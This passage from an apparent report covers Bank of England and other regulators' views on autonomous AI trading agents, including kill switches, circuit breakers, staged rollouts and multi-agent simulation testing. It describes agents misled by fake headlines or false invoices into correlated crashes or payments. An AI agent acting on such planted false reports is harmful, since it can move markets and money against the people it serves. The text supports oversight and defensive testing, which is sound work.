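The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in financial markets over the past year but has not yet proposed a specific rule for trading agents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time but would watch for herding (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

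The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that its Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that when a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, the Bank replied that it was already running simulations and scenario analysis.

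In a June speech, Breeden raised market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, as a question for research. She also said it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further in September and called for an AI kill switch.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as evidence that individual agents and groups of agents are hard to control, and says that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions, and that safeguards should grow with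 the agents' authority.

The same article reports the results of an October survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of the firms that completed it in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

Other international bodies have suggested revisiting circuit breakers. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that authorities and exchanges consider whether they need new ways to respond to AI-driven flash crashes. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, listed circuit breakers among the rules that authorities might need to adjust because of AI. Neither recommendation is binding. The events of August 2015 suggest that any new trading pause should cover closely linked securities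 together.

### What others could copy

Companies that use agents outside finance have no share price to watch, but they can still avoid changing every agent at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed in July 2024, and then waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, and companies that use agents could do the same with a new model or a change to their agents' instructions.

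Staged rollout works for faults that show up quickly. A new model that treats a particular kind of false report as true would pass every stage if no such report appeared during the rollout. Delay can also be dangerous. Breeden wants firms to install security fixes quickly, because attackers can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs.

Halts that don't depend on the agent should also transfer to other fields. Wang and Saxena point out that hospital ordering systems block doses outside a safe range, and that payment systems apply spending limits and fraud checks regardless of who is paying. If an agent accepts a false invoice, its payment still has to pass those checks. The signal for a halt should also come from outside the agent, such as from the bank's count of payments per minute.

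Stopping every agent at once is not always safe, however. A trading agent that stops leaves its owner holding shares, but a hospital whose triage agents all stopped at once would need enough staff to take over immediately. It might be safer to stop the agents in one department at a time, or to let the agents continue with only the least risky tasks.

Companies can also test many agents together before releasing them. Hall called for this in finance in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He wanted firms to train and test trading systems in simulated environments with many agents, and feared an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. The BIS says Project Logos, the central banks' simulated market, will also study what drives correlated behaviour and explore ways to change it.

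Testing one agent alone can miss the risk of correlated failure. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a fake headline rarely caused a crash with 100 DeepSeek agents but usually did with 200, although each agent behaved the same way in both cases. Testing many agents together need not be expensive, since the researchers checked their results in 15 simulated markets with about 10,000 calls to a live model.

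A company could test its accounting agents by sending the same misleading invoice to a thousand copies and counting how many pay it before a person could intervene. It should try many kinds of misleading invoice, since a model that resists one hoax may fall for another, as Luna did.
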